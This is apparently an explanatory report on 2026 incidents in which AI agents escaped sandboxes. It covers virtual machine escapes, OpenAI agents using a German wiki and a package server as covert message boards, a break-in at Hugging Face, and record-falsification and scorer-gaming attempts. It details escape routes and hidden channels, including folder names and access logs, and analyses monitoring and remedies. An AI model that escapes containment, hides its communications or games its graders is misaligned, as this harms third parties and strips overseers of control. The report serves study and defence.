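Each model made five attempts at each scenario, or 90 in all. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 84% of them and crashed the sandbox in the rest. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and cut the agent off. That assumes somebody investigates the crash, but an operator who just restarts the sandbox gives the agent another attempt.

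The benchmark is now so easy that it cannot distinguish the best models from one another, and it covers only ordinary containers. *AI Code Sandboxes*, a security comparison from June 2026, pointed out that no equivalent test of agents existed for stronger designs such as gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one, and Firecracker, a virtual machine with very few features. The benchmark's machines also had deliberate weaknesses and no monitoring, so its success rates do not predict how often an agent would break out of a well-defended system. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum and to run the container inside it.

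### The Mythos Preview sandbox test

Anthropic had already seen an early version of Mythos Preview get past a stronger set of limits. In a test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The computer was meant to reach only a few chosen online services. According to Anthropic, the model worked out a multi-step way to reach the wider internet and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of its method on several hard-to-find public websites without being asked.

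The researchers had believed that the network limits would hold, and learned from the email that the limits had failed. However, the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, were on a separate system with stronger protection, and the model did not show that it could reach them or any of Anthropic's internal systems. In a separate test by outside evaluators, Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current updates. Anthropic treats the outside results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because the model was still improving as its token budget grew.

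Mythos Preview also occasionally used the same network workaround during training, without being told to escape, to download data that let it take a shortcut in its task. Training involves a great many episodes, and the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of them and succeeded in about 0.01%.

Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour round of safety tests before letting staff use the model as an agent. Those tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic found only when it monitored the model's use inside the company. Anthropic says that the behaviour was rare and that its automated tests did not imitate very long sessions well. Running the same tests for longer might therefore have helped less than closely monitoring real work.

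### One virtual machine, updated twice

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the company's August 2026 test of the kind of virtual machine many developers use to confine agents. An employee asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in security work, to break out and read a flag on the host. Each time the agent succeeded or crashed the host, the employee strengthened the setup and let the agent try again.

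| Setup | Result | What the operator had not known |
|---|---|---|
| The usual machine, as it was | The host froze after about an hour | The host's kernel had a flaw that became public a few weeks earlier |
| The same machine with every available update | The agent escaped | The virtual machine relied on a networking library with flaws that the updates did not fix |
| Virtual machine software rebuilt from the latest source, with only the necessary features | The agent escaped | The latest software had flaws that its developers did not know about either |
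| Firecracker | The host froze, but the agent did not escape | The host's kernel still lacked some published fixes |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although the first was a crash. No public attack existed for the kernel flaw, so the agent wrote its own, which froze the host. The operator believes the agent would have escaped with more work.

The second result is the clearest example of the gap in knowledge. The operator had installed every update that the Linux distribution offered, as most guides recommend, but had never heard of the library that gave the virtual machine its network connection. The agent quickly worked out that the library was there, which version it was, and that two flaws in that version would together let the agent escape the virtual machine. Listing the components that the virtual machine loads and comparing them with their developers' latest versions would have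 alerted the operator to this library.

For the third attempt, the operator fetched the newest versions of that library and the virtual machine software. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours, reading source code and research papers, writing small test programs and abandoning several failed approaches. This time it needed three zero-days and an older kernel flaw to get out. The older flaw was still present because the operator had rebuilt the virtual machine software but not the host's kernel.

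Some defences did work. The agent found a flaw in the host's printing service, but a separate access control system kept that service away from the files needed for the attack. The agent could not reach another flaw, in the display code, because the operator had switched the display off. Both cases support giving a virtual machine as few features and connections as possible, which is also the idea behind Firecracker. Trail of Bits considers Firecracker a much harder target, but thinks the agent might have escaped from it with more time.

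### How far the result applies

The experiment involved one operator and one computer. The computer was in some ways an easy target, because it ran an older version of Debian Linux and the operator had turned off protections against known processor flaws. The agent noticed that these protections were off and tried to exploit the flaws, but could not do so reliably.

The operator ran the agent on the host and gave it remote access to the virtual machine, because escape attempts were likely to crash the machine and would have interrupted an agent running inside it. On the host, the agent could cheat, or look up facts about the host that an agent inside the machine would have to infer. Trail of Bits accepted the risk because it could inspect the final attack for cheating. Even so, the agent may have had an easier task than one confined from the start, especially one with no internet access for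 downloading source code.

The model was a specialist that had been told to escape. An ordinary coding agent may be less skilled at attacks, and most tasks give it no reason to attempt one, so the test does not measure how likely an escape is in normal use. It does show that a fully updated virtual machine from a mainstream distribution may not stop a capable agent that tries to get out. The test does not show whether an agent will try without being told to, but *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents did so in 2026, breaking out through a package server.

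Newer models have produced similar results against other barriers. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, in tests led by security experts, used previously unknown flaws to escape a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the host. In an outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model took control of the process running a common browser's script engine, but the testers had turned off the browser's sandbox. With the sandbox on, the model would have needed a second flaw to get out.

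An agent can also leak data without leaving its sandbox. Vercel Sandbox is a widely used tool for running code in isolation. The start-up AIR found a flaw in its network filter that could let an agent send information to servers outside the approved list (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). The filter itself was letting data through, so stronger separation from the host would not have fixed the flaw.

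### From disclosure to repair

Several of these escapes depended on flaws that developers had already fixed. A fix passes through several hands before it protects a particular machine:

1. The software's developers learn of the flaw and write a fix.
2. They publish it in the latest version of their source code, where anyone can read it and work out what was wrong.
3. The maintainers of each Linux distribution adapt the fix to the older versions that they support.
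4. The operator installs the update and, for a kernel, usually restarts the machine.

The third step can fail unnoticed. Distribution maintainers look for fixes that developers have marked as security-related, but developers do not always realise that a bug is also a security flaw. Trail of Bits' operator lacked at least two fixes for this reason, one in the networking library and one in the kernel. An agent that reads the source code can recognise such a flaw even without a label.

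Trail of Bits lists eight flaws that the agent found in the third round, a small example of the backlog of fixes in 2026. When Trail of Bits published the list, developers had fixed four of them. Two of those fixes had not reached the operator's distribution, and a third was not yet in the stable versions of the kernel. An operator who checked for updates every day would still have been exposed to most of the eight flaws.

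A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose flaws an agent could use to escape become public at random, at an average rate of r per month, and each stays open on the machine for an average of d months. At any moment, the machine has an average of r × d such flaws, and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − e^(−rd). The rates below are only illustrative.

| Average delay before repair | Chance of an open flaw at 1 new flaw a month | Chance at 1 new flaw every 5 months |
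|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 1% |
| 1 week | 21% | 5% |
| 6 weeks | 75% | 24% |
| 6 months | 99.8% | 70% |

Faster updates move the operator up the table, and removing components moves the operator to the right because there is less software that could have a flaw. The formula leaves out zero-days, which no update can fix until somebody reports them. Machine-checked proofs can rule out some of these flaws in advance, but only in verified software.

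News reports can blur the difference between a flaw that has no fix and one whose fix has not yet reached users. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, from July 2026, reports that researchers at Accomplish AI got Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a virtual machine on a Mac. The headline calls the flaw a zero-day, but the article adds that the kernel's developers had fixed it in mid-June. By late July, operators could have protected themselves by installing an update, if one was available to them.

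Sometimes the last delay in fixing a flaw comes from the operator. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July after agents had overloaded it, the new server still had a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, according to Green. Rebuilding a machine removes whatever an intruder has left on it, but reinstalling the same outdated software leaves it open to the same attack.

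## Web access meant for reading that also allowed writing

Trail of Bits' agent got out of its virtual machines by exploiting flaws in their software. In May 2026, agents run by OpenAI got past a simpler limit. OpenAI let them fetch web pages but not post anything. They found DSEwiki, an old German-language wiki for programmers that saved changes sent as ordinary page fetches, and used it as a message board for about a month.

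### Requests that should change nothing

A browser communicates with a website by sending it requests. Each request has an address, which can include details such as search terms, and a method, which indicates the kind of request. Opening a page sends a GET request, which asks the site for data. Submitting a form usually sends a POST request, which gives the site data to store or act on.

The current web standard, *HTTP Semantics* (2022), classes GET as a "safe" method, meaning that the sender asks only to read and does not expect the site to change anything. Search engines can therefore follow every link they find, and browsers can load pages in advance, without doing damage. If an address on a site triggers a deletion, the standard requires the site's owner to prevent GET requests from triggering it.

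Nothing on the internet enforces this. A site's software handles each request however its programmers wrote it to. DSEwiki runs on a version of UseModWiki, a wiki program from the early 2000s. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) traces the problem to a component that puts details from an address and from a submitted form in the same place. The wiki never checks how they arrived, so fetching a suitable address saves a page just as the edit form does. This design was once common. Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, had a similar feature and removed the last of it in 2015.

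### The Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005, Google released the Web Accelerator, a free program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind a page's links before the user clicked them. Some web applications had ignored the convention and made "delete" an ordinary link. When a logged-in user opened a page with such links, the accelerator fetched those too, and the application deleted the user's data. The software company 37signals warned other developers after its customers reported that pages were disappearing. Confirmation pop-ups gave no protection, because the accelerator fetched the links without running the code that displayed the pop-ups.

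The applications, not Google, had violated the standard. This hadn't caused problems before because search engines don't log in, so only people had followed those links.

By 2026, web developers had known for 21 years that a fetch can change data on a server. Unlike the accelerator, OpenAI's agents made such changes on purpose. The standard calls GET safe because the sender expects no change, but an agent that sends a GET request to save a page does expect one.

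### How the agents used DSEwiki

The agents had the harmless task of looking up statistics, such as wages from US census data, in several timed rounds. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*, the first round allowed fifteen minutes and later rounds about sixty seconds. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, found limits as short as 13 seconds in the agents' posts.

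Many agents worked through the same questions in the same order but at different speeds, so an agent that was ahead could post answers for those behind it. One posted a figure for Nevada, and another that received the same question twenty minutes later answered instantly. OpenAI gave the agents a reason to communicate by reusing its questions, and the short time limits strengthened that reason.

A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them. On 16 June the number of posts rose sharply, and the agents made roughly 13,000 edits in a week. At the peak the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began giving backup copies names that would come last.

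SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network, who browsed as a person would, first appeared on 21 June. The editing stopped the next day, apart from a brief burst on 1 and 2 July. The moderator needed five more weeks to clean up. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, now requires a password to edit it, ending 25 years of open access.

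### Why the counts differ

News reports give several figures for the number of posts, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | All the sites in the researchers' original report |
| About 17,000 posts | DSEwiki alone |
| More than 15,000 edits | DSEwiki alone, as reported by the news agency Reuters |
| 14,666 edits | The data that the researchers published for others to check |
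| 13,403 edits | The part of those data that comes from DSEwiki |

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) assigns all 18,000 posts to DSEwiki, but about 1,000 of them were on other sites. Similarly, 1,263 of the 14,666 edits in the published data were made elsewhere. Reuters' figure of "more than 15,000" for DSEwiki is compatible with the remaining 17,000 or so posts, but the published data contain only 13,403 edits to that site, and the coverage does not explain the difference.

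DSEwiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents then created around 4,584 pages, more than the 2,640 its own users had created since 2001. They posted under more than 3,700 names, though one agent may have used several.

### Who found it

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale Collective published the case on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They were looking for AI agents on the open internet and asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of software accept changes through GET requests. It listed forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for specific programs, UseModWiki was the second wiki it named.

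Other people soon found more sites. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*, put the number at over 20 by 10 September. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that most of one volunteer group's finds consisted of a handful of posts each, and that the volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it believes were OpenAI's had edited its wikis. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), almost all of the edits were tests, and general readers could not see the edited pages.

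### How the agents came to know

The agents seem to have learned at least partly by trial that they could get data out through DSEwiki. The first known attempt was on 11 May, and the first successful edit on DSEwiki came 13 days later. In between, agents made test edits on wikis' practice pages, mostly just the word "test", and tried other ways of getting data out.

But accounts of 11 May conflict. Willison and The Next Web describe test edits that evidently went through on other wikis. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis that day and did not succeed until 24 May. If the earlier edits did go through, the agents could already write to the web on 11 May and spent the next 13 days looking for a good place to meet. The search may also have begun earlier. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers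 say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Byrd said later finds pointed to activity both before and after the period in the original report.

The agents' recall of the weakness in UseMod wikis probably helped too. Willison writes that they "clearly knew" about it and searched for such sites. Kimi K3's answer makes this plausible, because it shows that a model can learn about the weakness from its training data. But it is weak evidence about what OpenAI's agents recalled, because Kimi K3 is a different model and the researchers' question already suggested that a GET request might write something. The agents had to think of that themselves. They could also have found the weakness by reading UseModWiki's public source code.

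It is also unclear how so many agents ended up on the same wiki when they had no other known way to communicate. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about it in training. If the agents were in training and those that used the wiki scored better, training would have reinforced its use, and later agents would have been inclined to use it from the start. A commenter on the researchers' post argues instead that each agent searched separately and DSEwiki came early on the list of sites to try. Copies of one model tend to make similar choices, so they could reach the same site without coordinating.

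Agents that started in late June should have gone straight to the wiki if training had taught the model about it, but should have kept testing other sites first if each agent was searching separately. OpenAI could presumably check this in its records. Outsiders mainly have the posts, which show what the agents did but seldom how they got the idea.

### What OpenAI has confirmed and disputed

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents "wrote to several internet sites". It said it had not disclosed this earlier because it considered the episode similar to other cases of misalignment (AI systems failing to follow human intentions) it had already described in its research publications. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the full statement, in which OpenAI also promised a framework for reporting such incidents.

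OpenAI did not reveal when it had learned of the wiki. Anonymous sources told Reuters that it was weeks before the report came out, and the visits on 21 June suggest that it was more than ten weeks before. The sources also said that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

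In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), Von Arx doubts that the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki case. This is hard to judge. If the visitors on 21 June were OpenAI's staff, the company already knew about the case, so disclosure could have helped only through outside pressure or advice. The agents behind the breach passed messages through OpenAI's internal package server, and the researchers think they were probably a separate group from the agents on the wiki.

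People also disagree about whether the agents were hacking. Reuters said the behaviour on the other sites was not hacking and was in some respects "closer to spam". But according to medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026), some agents also looked for security holes in DSEwiki itself and tried to pass as its administrator, and one expert regarded the attempts to manipulate the site as attempted hacking.

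### Why restricting the form of a request was not enough

OpenAI wanted to stop its agents from changing anything on the web. Its rule checked each request's method, which is easy to do, but the method only indicates what the request is supposed to do. The receiving site's software determines what it actually does. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agents had permission only to fetch pages, but DSEwiki's software gave them the authority to publish. OpenAI could not have discovered this by examining its own system, because the software that turned a fetch into an edit was on someone else's server.

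The messages would have got through even if every site had followed the standard. Sites normally record each fetch in a log, which the standard allows, and some sites publish their logs. Nolan reports that agents fetched one address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and that this recorded their queries in statistics anyone could read.

A public log of page visits can carry a message even if the agent may only fetch pages that already exist. On a site with 1,000 pages, the agent can choose two fetches in a row in 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 ways, enough to encode any whole number below a million. Two fetches would therefore have been enough to pass on the figure for Nevada, which was 20,369.

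One commenter on the researchers' post suggested giving agents a copy of the web stored on the operator's own server. Fetches would then never reach an outside site, and the operator would control the only logs. The copy would gradually go out of date, but that matters little for a test about published statistics. If an agent needs live pages, an allowlist of sites relevant to its task would leave far fewer places to write, though the operator would still have to check how each site handles a fetch.

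OpenAI could also have noticed sooner. The agents' traffic appears to have gone through a proxy, a server that OpenAI used to filter their requests. Thousands of fetches to a nearly abandoned wiki would have stood out in the proxy's records, especially during a task about official statistics. The question the researchers put to Kimi K3 would have been just as useful before the agents went online, when OpenAI was deciding whether to rely on GET requests being harmless.

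## OpenAI's package server and the Hugging Face breach

In the same weeks that some of OpenAI's agents were posting on DSEwiki, others were leaving messages on an internal server that OpenAI used to supply software packages, the ready-made code that other programs depend on. Agents found they could also store files on the server and reach the internet through it. In July 2026, about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the problem since May.

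### Two pictures of one server

An agent that writes or tests software often needs to install packages. If its sandbox could contact the public sites that distribute them, the agent would have internet access, which OpenAI wanted to prevent in many of its tests. OpenAI therefore ran Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, on its own network and gave agents access to it. When an agent requests a package, Artifactory downloads it from the public site, keeps a copy and passes it on. In its first statement about the breach, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages in this way.

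This was partly right, because the sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. But the server needed its own connection to download anything, and requests from agents created new entries in its storage. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, adds that many separate training and test runs used the same login.

| Feature of the server | Why OpenAI wanted it | What else it allowed |
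|---|---|---|
| Storage for copies of packages | To avoid downloading the same package repeatedly | Agents could save files and create folders that other agents could read |
| One login for many runs | To let every agent install packages | Agents in separate runs could find one another, and later turned the login into administrator access |
| A connection to public package sites | To fetch new packages | Agents could make the server contact other sites for them |

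The agents needed flaws in the software, some of them zero-days, to get administrator access and wider internet access, but not to leave messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the agents' behaviour for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that an agent with only the permissions needed to install packages could create folders. As they understand it, JFrog did not design Artifactory to stop its users from communicating. JFrog's manuals may well cover this, and it was an undocumented affordance only because OpenAI's understanding of the server did not include it.

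OpenAI could have discovered the shared storage in a few minutes by opening two sandboxes, using the agents' login to save a file from one, and looking for it from the other.

### How the agents found the other uses

OpenAI gives two dates for the first file an agent wrote to the server. Its table of events lists 20 April, but its main account begins on 8 May with an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet during training. OpenAI had accidentally made the task impossible, because it referred to documents on Google Drive that the agent could not reach. The agent tried to make the package server fetch the documents and failed, but it wrote a file to the server in the process.

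On 12 May another agent needed a protein database that it didn't have. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. The next day, other agents exploring the server found notes like this and began to add their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, partly by using information in the notes.

That same day, agents in an unrelated run wrote to Hugging Face through another service, a web cache that gave some runs supervised access to web pages. They used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. OpenAI found no evidence that this contributed to the July breach, but agents had found unexpected uses for both services that connected their sandboxes to the outside.

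The agents first learned what the server allowed by trial and error. An agent normally keeps nothing when its run ends, but these agents' notes stayed on the server, so later agents could read what earlier ones had needed hours to work out. OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, according to Willison's timeline of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. This model had access to the same server and its messages, and it later did most of the work in the attack on Hugging Face.

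On 26 June, agents used the shared login to gain administrator access and created administrator accounts for themselves. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software by exploiting a known flaw. They kept control of the server until OpenAI took it offline on 5 July.

### What staff saw and what they concluded

| Date | What staff saw | What they concluded or did | What they missed |
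|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not report the team's conclusion | Any agent that could install packages might find the same way out |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and a stepping stone | They advised that the run did not need to stop | Agents had gained administrator access the day before |
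| 4–5 July | The server failed under the agents' heavy use, and responders then found an unauthorised account, added scripts and changed settings | They rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaw behind the administrator access | The new server was still writable and still had a path to the internet |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data | The intruders were OpenAI's own agents |
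| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the server | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs | The connection with Hugging Face, which they found the next day |

The alert of 27 June looks like the best missed opportunity to prevent the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later. The responders already knew that agents were exchanging messages and using the server to reach other machines. OpenAI does not explain why they let the run continue. They may have expected some hacking in a test of hacking skill. If so, they were judging whether the behaviour suited the task, when they also needed to ask how a supposedly isolated agent could do it.

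By 5 July two groups of staff had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the outage either did not know about it or did not understand its importance. According to WIRED, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". Rebuilding the server erased the messages, but OpenAI did it to repair the server, not to stop the agents from communicating.

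On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, which could have suggested that the repair had worked. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 UTC that day, and by 00:06 the next day an agent had reached a public website.

OpenAI could also have noticed the problem by looking at what the server stored. The relevant part of the storage held about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of shared files. Of the rest, Wijk and colleagues estimate from a sample that fewer than 5% looked like the results of ordinary package use. Someone who opened ten entries at random would almost certainly have seen that agents were using the server for something else.

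### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym after the restart. On 8 July some of them began to communicate again, this time by creating folders and using their names as messages. The new server let users create folders without logging in, so removing the shared login did not stop them.

The agent that started the main message board had spent seven hours testing what it could do with folders before it thought of using their names to leave messages. It did not know that other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Its recorded reasoning reads like discovery rather than recall, but its training may have made the idea more likely to occur to it. OpenAI found that agents in training had occasionally improvised such channels and that training had reinforced the habit, so wiping the server could not remove what the model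 had already learned.

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and shared them. On 11 July agents combined such tokens with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on its servers. Within two days they had run code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

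The alert on 19 July came from a different break-in, in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. In a separate run that day, agents based on another model found key material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used it to become administrators. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same intruders.

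### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it. But the agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got the answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

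OpenAI's version of the test lacked that check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score". They could have submitted their answers on the first day.

The agents knew more than OpenAI's staff about what the package server allowed, but they too had relied on documentation that did not match the system. They were wrong about the scorer because they had learned about it from a paper that described a different setup, and this mistake gave them a reason to keep attacking after they had what they needed.

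The evidence for the motive is good but has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. These were far too long to read in full, so they relied on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

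In at least 96 of the records, agents had tested ways to falsify the record of what they did. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues report altered output in the records they received, though all the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests. It is unclear whether those records are the same logs OpenAI describes.

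### Impossible tasks

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The chance that a given task came up was therefore much higher if no model had ever solved it:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times as high.

An agent that can solve its task has little reason to explore a package server. Many of the agents that explored this one had concluded that their task was impossible, and ExploitGym gave them no acceptable way to report that. For example, the agent that started the main board had to use a flaw in a program to make it reveal a secret, but the program discarded the flaw's output.

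But some of the 198 tasks that were never solved may be very hard rather than impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which is more than the 22% that were never solved. Models may have solved some of the tasks involving those programs in unintended ways, since OpenAI's version did not check the method.

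Time probably also explains part of the 47-fold difference. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, and an agent with an unsolvable task keeps working for longer than one that finishes. OpenAI could separate the effect of being stuck from that of having more time to look around by comparing agents that had worked equally long on solved and unsolved tasks.

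OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, which made both effects stronger. Agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. Of the agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

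### How reward can teach an agent to look for gaps

OpenAI also looked for the origins of this behaviour in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If an agent scores well by using something its designers overlooked, training makes that more likely too.

OpenAI describes two such cases. In one, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It exploited a flaw in the testing setup to access the original, copied it and received a reward. In the other, an agent had to give a post on a simulated social media site a particular update time, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent explored the machine and found that its browser was running with full administrator rights. It used them to change the time and also received a reward.

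A simple model shows why broken tasks matter so much. Suppose an agent cannot finish a task with the tools provided and either stops or probes its surroundings for another way. Let p be the probability that it probes, and let R(probe) and R(stop) be the average rewards for each choice. Under one of the simplest training rules, the agent's tendency to probe changes in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (R(probe) − R(stop)).

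If stopping earns no reward and probing earns a reward of 1 one time in five, the second factor is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. Because this is positive, the agent learns to probe more, as long as it probes at least occasionally at first. On a task that works properly, the agent can do ordinary work instead of probing. If that work succeeds 60% of the time, the factor is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the agent learns to probe less.

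The gaps differ from task to task, so a model that goes through many broken tasks is likely to learn a general habit of checking what a machine allows when the normal tools fail. Fixing any one gap would not remove that habit. The habit would also explain why agents explored the package server, which was one of the few things they could reach from their sandboxes.

OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over one of the training runs behind the main model, particularly when tools or internet access were missing or broken. This fits the explanation but does not prove it. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a similar run in which probing earned no reward, and it says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. A model could also probe more just because it has become more capable.

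OpenAI says that infrastructure faults and small errors in settings are hard to avoid in training runs of this size, so removing every broken task would be difficult. Some shortcuts are also welcome, since users want agents that find quicker ways to do a job.

### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. In one passage of its technical report, OpenAI attributes the drop to the ChatGPT setup, while in another it gives a similar figure for Codex and calls the experiments preliminary.

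The result suggests that an operator can greatly change a model's behaviour without retraining it. OpenAI had tested the models in July with short, generic instructions and without the safeguards it uses for customers, so the breach is poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

This result is much weaker evidence that the problem is solved. OpenAI says only "can drop", without reporting how often the reduction was that large, the rates before and after, or the number of attempts. The test also measures behaviour that OpenAI already knew about, on the same set of tasks. An operator who writes different instructions or uses different software around the model may not get the same benefit.

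A large reduction may also not be enough when there are many agents. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a break-out.

| Chance per agent | Number of agents | Expected break-outs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 20,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 200,000 | 1 | 63% |

The calculation treats the agents as independent. In July they were not, because one agent's discovery soon reached hundreds of others.

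The production setup did not change what the package server allowed either. OpenAI deliberately leaves some safeguards out of tests like ExploitGym to measure the most a model can do, so the sandbox has to contain the model without them.

OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to read models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had monitored many training runs this way before July, but not these tests. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the run, and on 27 June the responders had an alert but let the run continue.

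### OpenAI's remedies

In the first days, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut off the sandboxes' outside connections. It moved the agents into small virtual machines and removed Artifactory from that research environment. On 25 July it stopped all use of the main model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

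OpenAI's longer-term plans include the following:

- **Network limits.** Two separate layers restrict what a sandbox can reach, so that one compromised service should not open a path to the internet. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still use.
- **Testing.** OpenAI's own models will regularly try to break the limits on its research systems.
- **Monitoring.** Automatic monitors must read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests.
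- **Stopping a run.** Severe alerts reach staff at any hour, and staff should pause the run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- **Training.** Graders will reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training tasks will teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

The 30-minute rule would probably have made the most difference on 27 June, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. Regular testing deals most directly with the difference between the permissions OpenAI thought the server had and its real ones. If OpenAI had used a model in April to try writing to the server and reaching the internet through it, it could have learned then what its agents discovered over the following weeks.

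In the simple model of training, if stopping on a broken task earns a reward of 0.5 and probing still earns 0.2 on average, the agent learns to probe less. But if stopping also earns 0.5 on a hard task that ordinary work would solve 30% of the time, the agent learns to give up on that task. The grader therefore has to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones, and ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks show how uncertain that can be.

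### Independent criticism

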